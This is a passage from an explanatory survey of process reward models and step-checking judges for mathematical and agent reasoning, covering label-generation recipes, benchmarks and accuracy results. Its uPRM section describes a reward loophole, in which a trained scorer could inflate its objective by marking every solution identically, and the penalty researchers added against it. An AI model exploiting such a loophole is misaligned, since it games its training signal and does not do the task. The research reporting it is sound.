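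R-PRM, the judge that analyses each step in a separate call, was trained in a similar way. According to *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025), R-PRM's developers had a more capable model write critiques and kept those that agreed with the labels in PRM800K. Rizvi and colleagues object that both methods depend on step labels, which are scarce and may not exist outside mathematics. Khalifa and colleagues suggest using Monte Carlo labels instead, but errors in those labels would carry over into the filter. Xiong and colleagues use no filter and train their judge by reinforcement learning on Monte Carlo labels, so wrong labels affect the judge's own reward.

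### Relative progress and code checks

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, keep the continuations but change the rule for reading them. They divide the share of successful continuations after a step by the share before it:

relative progress = success rate after the step ÷ success rate before the step

A step counts as correct if its relative progress is at least 0.8. If the completer succeeded 90% of the time after Mia's step 1 and 25% after step 2, the relative progress of step 2 would be 0.28, so the step would count as wrong even though its hard estimate is 1. In a difficult problem, a step that lowers the success rate from 10% to 9% would still count as correct.

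A ratio of two estimates is sensitive to sampling noise, so Zhao and colleagues use 32, 64 or 128 continuations per step, with the most for the hardest problems. Even with 64 continuations, a harmless step that leaves the true success rate at 50% has about an 11% chance of measuring below 0.8. With a threshold of 1, nearly half of such steps would be labeled wrong. This may be why a threshold of 1 gave a ProcessBench score of 72.3, below the 73.2 from ordinary hard estimates, while a threshold of 0.8 gave 75.2.

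Zhao and colleagues generate the critiques with QwQ-32B, a later version of the model used for ThinkPRM's critiques. It analyses each step in words and then writes a short program to check it. For Mia's step 2, the program might multiply 3 by 2. A computer runs it, and the output, 6, is added to the critique before the model continues. If the output contradicts the analysis, the model rechecks the step until the two agree. After the last step, it gives the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. If any of its verdicts differs from the relative-progress label, Zhao and colleagues discard the whole solution. This removes about 51% of the data and leaves 23,000 examples.

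The code contributes less than the written analysis. With a vote over eight critiques per step, a judge trained on the analyses alone scored 78.8 on ProcessBench, one trained on the code alone scored 69.6, and one trained on both scored 80.5. This is plausible because a program can easily catch a multiplication error but is less help in deciding whether Mia's discount should raise or lower the price.

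### One pass over a reference solution

Labeling steps with continuations uses only the final answer, even when a dataset includes complete worked solutions. SPARE, the method of Rizvi and colleagues, has a language model compare the solution being labeled directly with the reference solution. In a single generation, the model takes each step in turn, identifies the relevant parts of the problem and the reference solution, explains its assessment, and labels the step correct or incorrect. The prompt includes five worked examples of this process.

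Solutions rarely divide the work in the same way, so one step may correspond to several steps in the reference. Mia's step 4 calculates and applies the discount. If the reference does this in two steps, the model has to compare step 4 with both. About a fifth of the steps in the researchers' hand-labelled examples needed this kind of comparison.

Rizvi and colleagues checked the labels on 56 of these examples from MATH, using Llama-3 8B as the annotator. SPARE labelled 76.2% of steps correctly and Monte Carlo estimation 76.4%, but SPARE used an average of 4,591 tokens, compared with 10,569 for Monte Carlo estimation. The methods made different mistakes. Among steps that matched a single reference step, Monte Carlo estimation caught more of the wrong ones (85%, compared with 70% for SPARE) but also rejected more of the correct ones (33%, compared with 16%). Combining the methods might therefore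 help, as it did for the Qwen team.

Models trained on these labels have so far been lenient. Rizvi and colleagues used the labels to train step scorers rather than judges. On the three harder parts of ProcessBench, their 8-billion-parameter scorer accepted 82% to 92% of correct solutions but located the first error in only 3% to 6% of flawed ones. A smaller scorer based on Qwen2.5-3B located the first error in 11% to 16%, so the choice of model matters as well as the labels. The training set was also small, at about 40,000 examples.

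### Voting in place of a known answer

All the recipes above need either human step labels or known answers. *ScalePRM* replaces both with repeated checking. The researchers sampled eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems and had Qwen3-32B verify every solution 16 times without seeing the answer. The majority vote on each step became its label. A judge that explains its verdicts also needs text to imitate, so the researchers randomly chose one of the verifications whose verdicts all matched the vote.

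To test the labels, they annotated 75 solutions with 788 steps themselves, without seeing the automatic labels. The vote matched their annotations on 89% of the steps, and a single verification matched on 76%. If each verification were right 76% of the time on every step, independently of the others, a vote among 16 would be right about 98% of the time. The vote's 89% is well below that, so the verifications, like CAPO's critiques, are evidently far from independent.

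The voted labels also produced a better judge. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 when trained on labels from a single verification. Training on labels from a verifier that saw the known answer gave 66.4, slightly below the voted labels, partly because a known answer can bias the verifier. But those labels also appear to come from one verification per solution, so the result leaves open whether seeing the answer would help when several verifications are combined by vote.

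A model can learn from its own combined verdicts, without a stronger verifier, provided that it is right more often than wrong on most steps. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote the solutions, verified them and served as the starting point for the judge, voting raised the score from 61.8 to 65.1.

### Labels from a model's own probabilities

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, also train without human labels or known answers, but their method, uPRM, needs no written verifications. It relies on the probabilities a language model assigns to the next token. The researchers insert a "+" after each step before a supposed first error and a "−" after the error itself. They then read off how probable the model finds each of these marks:

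score of position j = log P("+" after step 1) + … + log P("+" after step j − 1) + log P("−" after step j)

Suppose the model gives "+" a probability of 0.95 after Mia's step 1 and 0.4 after step 2. The probability that the first error is in step 2 is then 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, and the score is the logarithm of this number. The probability that the first error is in step 1 is 0.05, and the remaining 0.38 is split among the later steps and the possibility that there is no error.

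Scores for single solutions are unreliable, so Gadetsky and colleagues score about 13 solutions together in one long text. The marks on earlier solutions act as examples for later ones, and a set of marks gets a high joint score if it is consistent across the batch. They use reinforcement learning to train a step scorer, built on the same model, to propose the marks with the highest joint score.

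This objective has a loophole. The joint score can become very high if the scorer marks every solution as having its error in step 1, or marks them all as error-free, because the model then just continues the pattern. The researchers subtract a penalty when these two categories together make up more than about three quarters of a batch. They also reward the scorer for keeping some uncertainty, so that it doesn't settle on one set of marks too early. Training took 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for a scorer trained on human labels for the same solutions.

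On ProcessBench, uPRM improved on the original model's single-solution scores by 8.5 points of balanced F1 on grade-school problems and by about 13 points on the two Olympiad-level sets. The 15% improvement in the paper's abstract refers to a narrower measure, the share of first errors located in flawed Omni-MATH solutions, which rose from 19% to 34%. Gadetsky and colleagues credit joint scoring for the gains, but the baseline had neither joint scoring nor any training, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

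The starting point was low, and uPRM's average over the four parts of ProcessBench is about 48. ScalePRM, which used the same 14-billion-parameter model and also had no known answers, reached 65.1. The most likely explanation is that ScalePRM's verifier writes out its checks, while uPRM's labels come from a model that has to judge each step immediately. When choosing among eight solutions, uPRM picked a right answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for its counterpart trained on human labels. However, all the PRMs in that comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so the test barely distinguishes good labels from bad ones.

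### Labels after the first error

Few of these training sets would teach a judge to catch a second mistake, such as the one in Mia's step 4, since PRM800K's labels and ThinkPRM's critiques mostly stop at the first. Monte Carlo estimation gives little information about later steps, because once a solution has gone wrong, continuations fail whether or not the next step is sound. The Qwen team deletes all steps after the first one whose hard estimate is 0, and Zhao and colleagues set the success rates of those steps to 0. In uPRM, the scorer learns to predict only the position of the first error.

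SPARE and ScalePRM label every step, so they could supply training data for a judge like CAPO's. But ProcessBench scores only whether a judge finds the first error, so ScalePRM's gains on it don't show that the trained judge can find later ones.

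## How accurately do judges find the wrong steps?

Researchers measure a judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with labels from human experts. The result depends on the scoring formula and even more on the difficulty of the solutions. A model that finds most errors in solutions to grade-school problems can miss nearly all the errors in proofs of Olympiad problems.

### Balanced F1

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is misleading when errors are rare. If one step in ten is wrong, a judge that approves every step is right 90% of the time. A judge that accepts 97% of the correct steps and catches 15% of the wrong ones is right about 89% of the time, so it scores slightly lower even though it finds some errors and the first judge finds none.

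Balanced F1 measures accuracy separately on correct and erroneous items and takes the harmonic mean of the two:

balanced F1 = 2 × a × b ÷ (a + b)

Here a is the accuracy on correct items and b the accuracy on erroneous ones. A judge that approves everything has a = 100% and b = 0, so it scores zero, as does a judge that rejects everything. The judge with 97% and 15% scores 26, although the ordinary average of its accuracies is 56. Zheng and colleagues use the harmonic mean in ProcessBench because it penalizes both judges that are too critical and judges that can't find errors.

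When a judge labels every step, each step is an item, and flipping a coin scores 50. When it looks for the first error, each solution is an item, and the judge gets credit for a flawed solution only if it names the exact step. For Mia's solution, only "step 2" would count. Random guessing scores far below 50 on this task, so scores from the two tasks are not comparable.

### Three tests

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models, and a judge has to find only the first error. Because the models broke their text into paragraphs inconsistently, Zheng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct divide the solutions into steps of more even size. Three experts then labelled each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but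 also removes the most contentious cases. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three experts all chose the same step for only 47.8%.

In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) ask judges to find all the wrong steps in a solution. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain particular faults, such as a contradiction between two steps or a missing condition. The test has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. On average, a solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and approved over 92% of the changes. Pandit and colleagues object that inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own.

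PRMBench also counts redundant steps as faults, even when they are true. The Qwen team's largest step scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 50.4 on redundant steps but averaged 73.9 on the categories for false or inconsistent statements. Its low score on redundancy probably reflects a difference in standards more than an inability to find mistakes.

PRMBench scores are a weighted combination of two ordinary F1 scores, one for correct steps and one for wrong steps, which penalizes lenient models less than balanced F1 does. ReasonEval-7B, a step scorer, accepted 95.5% of correct steps and caught 21.2% of wrong ones, while GPT-4o accepted 82.9% and caught 58.2%. Their balanced F1 scores would be 35 and 68, but their PRMBench scores are 60 and 67. Human volunteers scored 83.8 on PRMBench, and the best models in the original study scored 68.8. GPRM, which Zhang and colleagues trained to read the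 whole solution when judging each step, has since reached 74.6.

Hard2Verify, which Pandit and colleagues published in October 2025, is much smaller and much harder. Its 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total, were written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for 80 mathematical competition problems made public between July 2024 and July 2025. The 52 annotators spent over 500 hours on the labels. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average and was followed by three rounds of review. The annotators also marked a step as wrong if it cited a theorem without meeting its conditions or left out a case. By this strict standard, 42% of the steps were wrong, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72.

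### Results on Olympiad-level solutions

The table shows seven of the 29 models that Pandit and colleagues tested. All figures are percentages or balanced F1 scores, and the last column is for finding only the first error.

| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Balanced F1, all steps | Balanced F1, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
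| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (step scorer) | 89.5 | 22.1 | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 96.8 | 15.3 | 26.4 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 2.5 |

Several of these models had done well on ProcessBench, which also tests finding the first error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 there but 37.3 here, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fell from 61.2 to 16.4, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The Llama model located the first error in about 1% of the flawed solutions.

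The main cause is leniency. Weaker judges catch fewer of the wrong steps and accept more of the correct ones, and the weakest approve nearly every step, right or wrong. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at a single point and then treated it as an identity between polynomials. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, approved the step without mentioning the error. It also approved a proof by cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 had omitted a case.

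Strict labels cannot fully explain this leniency. They count steps built on an earlier mistake as wrong, so a judge that finds only the original mistake misses many wrong steps. But Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct flagged at least one step in only 31.7% of the flawed solutions, compared with 93.7% for GPT-5. In the other 68.3%, it accepted every step, including the original mistake.

Model size doesn't explain the differences either. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 47.6 on all steps, well above the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and gpt-oss-20B scored 70.9. Both gpt-oss models are reasoning models, unlike the two Qwen models.

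The step scorer approved most steps but still flagged at least one step in 44% of the fully correct solutions, because a long proof gives many chances for a false alarm. Its published percentages also appear to come from only about half of the 200 solutions, so they can be compared only approximately with the judges' scores.

### What leniency means for a training reward

CAPO uses Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge in some training runs and Llama-3-70B-Instruct in others. Hard2Verify doesn't include the Llama model, which averaged only 29.1 on ProcessBench, less than half the Qwen model's score.

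Conditions are more favourable for the judge in CAPO than in Hard2Verify, because it sees a reference solution and the policies are far weaker than GPT-5. Pandit and colleagues found that all three judges they compared caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solution writers, more easily than errors by the other two. Problem difficulty also matters. On ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct located the first error in 62.8% of flawed solutions to grade-school problems but only 36.6% of those to Omni-MATH problems, according to Zhang and colleagues. It accepted over 90% of the correct solutions in both sets. This judge would therefore give a usable signal early in training on easy problems and a much weaker one as the problems get harder.

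The share of a judge's flags that are right depends on how common errors are as well as on the judge's accuracy, so balanced F1 doesn't show it. On Hard2Verify, where 42% of the steps are wrong, about 91% of the steps GPT-5 flags are wrong. If only one step in ten were wrong and GPT-5 kept the same accuracy on correct steps and on wrong ones, that share would fall to 61%. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, it would be 34%.

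### Longer checks, more votes and better questions

Pandit and colleagues found that judges did considerably better when they reasoned for longer. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, gpt-oss-20B rose from 59.7 to 70.9 at labelling every step, gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 to 74.6, and GPT-5 improved by 12% of its starting score. Sampling up to 16 verdicts from gpt-oss-20B at its lowest setting and taking a majority vote made almost no difference. They suggest that checking is a sequential task, so it benefits more from one careful reading than from many quick ones.

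Another explanation is that a majority vote misses any error that most critiques miss. If three independent critiques each catch a subtle error with probability 0.3, the majority catches it with probability 0.22, which is worse than a single critique. The probability that at least one of the three catches it is 0.66.

Pooling flags from several runs can catch wrong steps that a single run misses. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave Hard2Verify's prompt to GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from 2026, and counted a step as wrong if any of eight runs flagged it. This caught about 90% of the wrong steps, more than GPT-5 had caught in one run.

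The drawback is more false alarms. Barkallah and colleagues reduced them by 28% with a different procedure. A model first rewrites the proof as a set of short modules, each with its own premises and conclusion. It then checks each module separately and maps the errors back to the original steps. The share of errors caught stayed about the same, but the method needs many model calls per solution.

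Accuracy also depends on how the question is worded. Pandit and colleagues asked models either to name the first wrong step or to label every step, taking the first "no" as the answer. Labelling every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for finding the first error from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. It forces the model to look at each step, which seems to help only if the model can assess the step. CAPO's prompt has the judge list only the numbers of the wrong steps, so the judge doesn't have to give a verdict on every step.

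### Is checking easier than solving?

If checking a solution is easier than writing it, a judge can supervise policies as strong as itself. Pandit and colleagues tested whether checking is easier by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge the steps of their own solutions. On most problems, the share of steps a model judged accurately was higher than the share it had written correctly. The researchers conclude that judges may not need to be as powerful as the models they check.

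This comparison is a weak test of judging. A judge that approves every step agrees with the experts on exactly the steps that are correct, so its judging score equals its solving score. Catching a few errors without raising false alarms makes the judging score higher, so the result doesn't rule out judges that miss most mistakes.

Pandit and colleagues also observe that the ranking of judges roughly follows the models' ability to solve hard problems, which suggests that some solving ability is necessary. To examine this relationship more closely, *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had eleven models write proofs for 31 doctoral-level problems and judge 91 existing proofs of the same problems. The rank correlation between the models' proving ability and their balanced F1 as judges was 0.21, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

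The figure is low because better provers caught more errors but also rejected more sound proofs, and the two effects largely cancelled out. Proving ability had a correlation of 0.78 with rejecting invalid proofs and −0.49 with accepting valid ones. These numbers come from few models and problems, but the pattern fits Hard2Verify, where weak solvers approved nearly everything.

### Accuracy in 2026

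Language models already score so high on the easier half of ProcessBench that it leaves little room to measure improvement. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports a check of Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 solutions to grade-school and MATH problems. The model located the first error exactly in 85 of 100 flawed solutions, came within one step in 94, and accepted 97 of 100 correct ones, which gives a balanced F1 of about 91. OpenAI's o1-mini had already scored 93.2 and 88.9 on the same two sets in 2024, so scores have barely changed in two years. The remaining misses may be partly due to the labels, since the first three experts all agreed on where the error was in only 59% to 67% of the flawed solutions in these sets.

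Advanced proofs are still difficult for language models to judge. Kong and colleagues collected 888 proofs by language models, mostly of undergraduate and doctoral-level results, and had experts separate fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix. They gave each judge two scores. The first covers only the verdict on the whole proof. The second also requires the judge to locate the errors and give sound reasons, which another language model checks by comparing the judge's answer with the experts' analysis.

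| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1 with location and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5 | 55.2 | 68.9 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

Strong models can now be lenient too. Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best prover on the undergraduate problems but accepted more than 60% of the invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 also errs in the other direction. It rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as a gap. All five models score lower when they have to locate and explain the error, so some of their correct rejections rest on the wrong reasons. The last column is more relevant for a reward that penalizes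 individual steps.

These scores probably understate accuracy on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which a smaller judge had given inconsistent verdicts. Training on expert annotations helps. They trained a 35-billion-parameter judge this way and accepted a proof only if it passed all eight of the judge's checks. On 94 held-out proofs, this judge reached a balanced F1 of 82.1 for the verdict alone, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5.

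In research mathematics, judges still miss a large share of the errors. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected a specific mistake. Eight pooled runs of GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of the 109 known errors and raised several other objections per paper, some of which may have been justified. The researchers also tested the stronger GPT-5.5 on 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which referees had found 24 errors. When the model read each proof as a whole, it found 54% of these errors, and 76% of its objections matched an error the referees had found. Checking the proofs module by module raised the share of errors found to 66%, which is only about three more errors.

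*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested 20 leading models on proofs based on the US national Olympiad, with inserted errors, and found that their grades still fell short of the level of agreement among experts. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) found better results on research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, where critiques by a model other than the one that wrote the proof separated correct proofs from incorrect ones well.

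Cheaper models are sometimes good enough to judge whether a whole proof is correct. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found smaller open models at most about 10% less accurate than the leading ones, though up to 25% less consistent. With better prompts, Qwen3.5-35B matched Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best cheap open models agreed with pass-or-fail grades as well as leading models did, at 1% to 10% of the cost. These results don't show that cheap models can locate the errors.

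### Outside mathematics

Skill in checking mathematics doesn't always carry over to other fields. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, cite evidence that leading process reward models struggle with commonsense reasoning. They trained their own on planning puzzles, such as rearranging stacked blocks, where a program can determine the value of every move. Adding these puzzles to mathematical training data improved the models most on benchmarks outside mathematics.

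Much recent work concerns agents, which are language models that carry out a task through a long series of actions, such as searching a website or editing code. The judge reads the record of a failed run and tries to name the step that caused the failure. Studies usually report the share of runs in which it names exactly the right step.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPRM on such records from simulated household tasks, online shopping and general assistant questions. Although they had trained it on mathematics, its 14-billion-parameter version found the earliest error in 54.0% of cases. GPT-4.1 found it in 28.0% with a direct prompt and in 45.0% with the best specialized method. This shows that some of the skill transfers from mathematics. However, GPT-4.1 is a weak baseline, since it scored only 24.7 on Hard2Verify's step-labelling task.

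Newer models also do poorly on long runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and none led in every field. On software engineering, the two open models named the right step in only 17.9% and 19.1% of cases. Errors in locating the failure grew with run length, even within a single field. The models were better at recognizing that a run had failed than at locating the failure.

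Judges find wrong steps more accurately with a specialized search procedure than with a single reading. In *FALAT* (2026), the best model without such a procedure found the decisive step in 38.8% of automatically generated runs and 18.9% of hand-crafted ones. Tracing the dependencies between steps raised these figures to 46.0% and 29.1%.

Some of the misses may be disagreements about labels. *AgentAtlas* (2026) found that judges were often off by a single step, and suggests that some of them pick the observation that reveals an error, while the label marks the decision that caused it. But judges do have trouble with early mistakes. The diagnostic system in *TrajAudit* (2026) located 54% to 57% of the errors that occurred in the middle of a coding run, but only 19% to 26% of those in the first fifth. It often picked a later step, where a flawed plan first had a visible effect. A reward based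 on that verdict would penalize the action that carried out the plan rather than the decision to adopt it.

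## Do judges that write critiques beat models that only score steps?

In mathematics, judges that write critiques usually find errors better than step scorers and need far fewer labels to train, but they use much more computation. Outside mathematics, in the most careful comparison so far, a judge trained to label steps did no better overall than scorers that use much less computation, and a judge that gave a single verdict on the whole solution did better than all of them.

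### A hundredth of the labels

Khalifa and colleagues compared ThinkPRM with a step scorer built on the same model. They trained the scorer on all of PRM800K, which gave it 712,000 step labels from 98,000 solutions. ThinkPRM was trained on only about 8,000 step labels but scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench. This score measures only whether a judge recognises a flawed solution as flawed, not whether it identifies the first wrong step, so it isn't comparable with most other ProcessBench scores.

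ThinkPRM was also better at helping a generator find right answers, although the tests were small. When the verifier scored candidate next steps and the generator continued from the best ones, ThinkPRM led the model that only scores steps by about 5 points on 100 problems from MATH. In choosing among finished solutions, it led by 8 points on 86 doctoral-level physics questions and by 4.5 points on 200 programming problems. These leads amount to about five, seven and nine problems, but they all favor ThinkPRM and were largest on the harder problems, where a written check should help most.

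ThinkPRM and the scorer were built on the same pretrained model, but ThinkPRM used more computation because it typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens about each solution, while the scorer writes none. Extra computation can also make a judge more accurate, whereas a step scorer gives the same scores however often it reads a solution. When Khalifa and colleagues made ThinkPRM recheck its own critiques on 200 Omni-MATH solutions, its lead over the scorer grew to 15 points.

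### A small judge with eight critiques

Zhao and colleagues built GenPRM, a judge that checks steps in words and with code. They report that its 7-billion-parameter version, with eight critiques per solution, scored higher on ProcessBench than the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter scorer. The table also shows the models' scores on Omni-MATH, the hardest part of the test for most of them.

| Model | Training examples | First errors located, Omni-MATH | Correct solutions accepted, Omni-MATH | Balanced F1, all four parts |
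|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen scorer, 7B | 344,000 | 55.2% | 83.0% | 73.5 |
| Qwen scorer, 72B | 344,000 | 64.8% | 78.8% | 78.3 |
| GenPRM without critiques, 7B | 23,000 | 45.5% | 72.6% | 60.0 |
| GenPRM, 7B, one critique | 23,000 | 63.5% | 77.4% | 75.2 |
| GenPRM, 7B, eight critiques | 23,000 | 70.0% | 85.1% | 80.5 |
| GenPRM, 32B, one critique | 23,000 | 70.3% | 75.5% | 77.6 |
| GenPRM, 32B, eight critiques | 23,000 | 76.3% | 84.2% | 82.6 |

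The most informative comparison is with the model in the third row, which Zhao and colleagues trained on the same solutions and labels as GenPRM. It answers yes or no for each step without writing anything first, so it works much like a step scorer. Writing one critique raised the score from 60.0 to 75.2. The Qwen team's 7B scorer comes within two points of that after training on 15 times as many examples. The backbones differ, since GenPRM starts from a model with extra training in long reasoning, but critiques seem to largely make up for a lack of training data.

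A single critique locates more errors than the 7B scorer but also rejects more correct solutions. Voting over eight critiques locates more errors than a single critique and rejects fewer correct solutions, but it doesn't help when most critiques miss an error. On grade-school problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter GenPRM located only 37.0% of first errors with one critique and 34.8% with eight.

The comparison with the 72B scorer leaves out computation. On MATH problems, GenPRM writes an average of 2,771 tokens per critique, so eight critiques take about 22,000. A 7B model does about a tenth as much computation per token as a 72B model, so those critiques take about as much computation as 2,200 tokens would on the larger model. The scorer only reads the solution, which is usually several hundred tokens long. The 7B judge therefore probably uses several times as much computation as the 72B scorer.

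Unlike scores, critiques can also show a model what to fix. Zhao and colleagues asked Gemma-3-12B to revise its solutions using GenPRM's critiques of the steps that GenPRM had rejected. After three rounds, Gemma's average accuracy on four mathematical tests rose from 48.9% to 55.4%, but only to 50.8% when it used its own critiques.

### Four verifiers under one protocol

These results come from teams testing their own judges, mostly on mathematics. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee and colleagues trained four kinds of verifier on the same backbones and compared them in mathematics and 13 other fields:

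- An **outcome scorer** reads the solution and outputs one number, the probability that it is correct.
- A **step scorer** gives the solution the lowest of its step scores.
- An **outcome judge** writes a critique and then answers yes or no to whether the solution is correct.
- A **process judge** follows ThinkPRM's recipe. It writes a critique with a verdict on each step, and then answers yes or no for the solution as a whole.

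For both judges, the solution's score is the probability of "yes", averaged over 10 or 16 critiques. The outcome judge also checks the steps, because its prompt tells it to verify the solution step by step, but it doesn't have to label each one.

In mathematics, Lee and colleagues' results matched earlier work. They trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on PRM800K and had them choose among 16 solutions to each problem from GSM8K and MATH. The step scorer beat the outcome scorer, both judges beat both scorers, and the outcome judge was slightly ahead of the process judge. The outcome models also benefited from the human step labels, because in this experiment their training counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct.

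The broader test used MMLU-Pro, which has ten-choice questions in 14 fields, including law, psychology, engineering and mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the training solutions, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled their steps. The table shows how often 14-billion-parameter verifiers picked a right answer from 16 solutions, broken down by the model that wrote them.

| Solutions written by | Majority vote | Outcome scorer | Step scorer | Process judge | Outcome judge |
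|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 67.4 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 64.3 | 70.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 62.2 | 64.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 76.0 |

The outcome judge won every time, beating the process judge by 2 to 6 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that the process judge is "not competitive", which is fair when there are few solutions to choose from. With two or four solutions, the process judge came last of the four verifiers for all five models that wrote solutions. With 16, it was within about 1.5 points of both scorers, and it beat them on solutions by Gemma and the larger Llama model.

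Lee and colleagues also tested the verifiers on medical and legal exams without training them on those exams, and both judges did much better than both scorers. When the researchers trained separate verifiers for each field, so that each had much less data, the scorers' accuracy fell sharply and the judges' changed little. This agrees with ThinkPRM's and GenPRM's results on small training sets. We therefore still need to explain why asking a judge to label the steps made it worse at recognising right answers, but not a general failure of judges.

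Part of the explanation may be that the test counts only the final answer, while the step labels also depend on other criteria. Llama-3.1-70B, which labelled the steps, was prompted to mark a step as bad if it was incorrect, off-topic or hard to verify. A process judge that learns this standard will reject some solutions with right answers, and the test counts each of those rejections as a mistake.

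### Small errors add up

Lee and colleagues' first explanation is that a process judge has more chances to go wrong on a longer solution. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, and rejects any solution with a flagged step. The probability that it accepts a correct solution with T steps is

P(accept) = 0.98^T

The judge accepts 90% of correct 5-step solutions but only 36% of correct 50-step solutions. To accept 90% of the 50-step solutions, it would have to reduce its false alarms to about 0.2% of steps.

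The researchers also prove a more general result. They measure a verifier's error as the difference between the logarithms of its estimated probability that a solution is correct and the true probability. For a step scorer, they show that

average squared error ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T

σ² is a lower bound on the average variance that each step adds to the error. Errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated, and ρ limits how strongly nearby errors can cancel. If errors in different steps are uncorrelated and σ² is 0.01, the typical error is at least 0.22 for 5 steps, which puts the estimated probability off by a factor of about 1.25, and at least 0.71 for 50 steps, which puts it off by a factor of about 2. The bound is higher for a process judge, because sampling a critique adds randomness to each step. For outcome models, the average squared error stays below a constant that doesn't depend on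 length.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. It requires σ² to be greater than 2kρ, so that new errors outweigh cancellation. It also assumes that the verifier multiplies the step probabilities, whereas the step scorer in the experiments takes their minimum and the process judge gives a final yes or no. Finally, it assumes that the variance of an outcome model's error has a ceiling regardless of the solution's length, and this accounts for most of the difference between the two kinds of model in the theorem. But a long solution could be harder for an outcome judge too, because it has to read every step to find a mistake.

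The experiments support the explanation more strongly for the process judge than for the step scorer. Lee and colleagues grouped solutions by length, from one or two steps up to 162, and found that both process models did worse relative to the outcome models as length increased. Across the 14 fields, they also correlated the average number of steps with each verifier's improvement over a majority vote. The correlation was −0.61 for the process judge, −0.06 for the step scorer, 0.32 for the outcome scorer and 0.40 for the outcome judge. With only 14 fields, a correlation weaker than about ±0.53 could plausibly be due to chance, and only the process judge's is stronger than that.

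On solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, changing how the step scorer combined its scores made little difference. It picked right answers 64.9% of the time with the minimum or the product, 64.2% with the last step's score and 63.6% with the average. If accumulated errors were its main problem, the choice should have mattered more, because one false alarm affects an average much less than a minimum.

Some related evidence comes from searches that check a solution while a model is writing it. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that checking only every second, third or fourth step could give better accuracy than checking every step, especially with larger compute budgets. This could be because fewer verdicts mean fewer chances for a false alarm, because they leave more computation for generating candidates, or both.

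### Solutions that recover from an error

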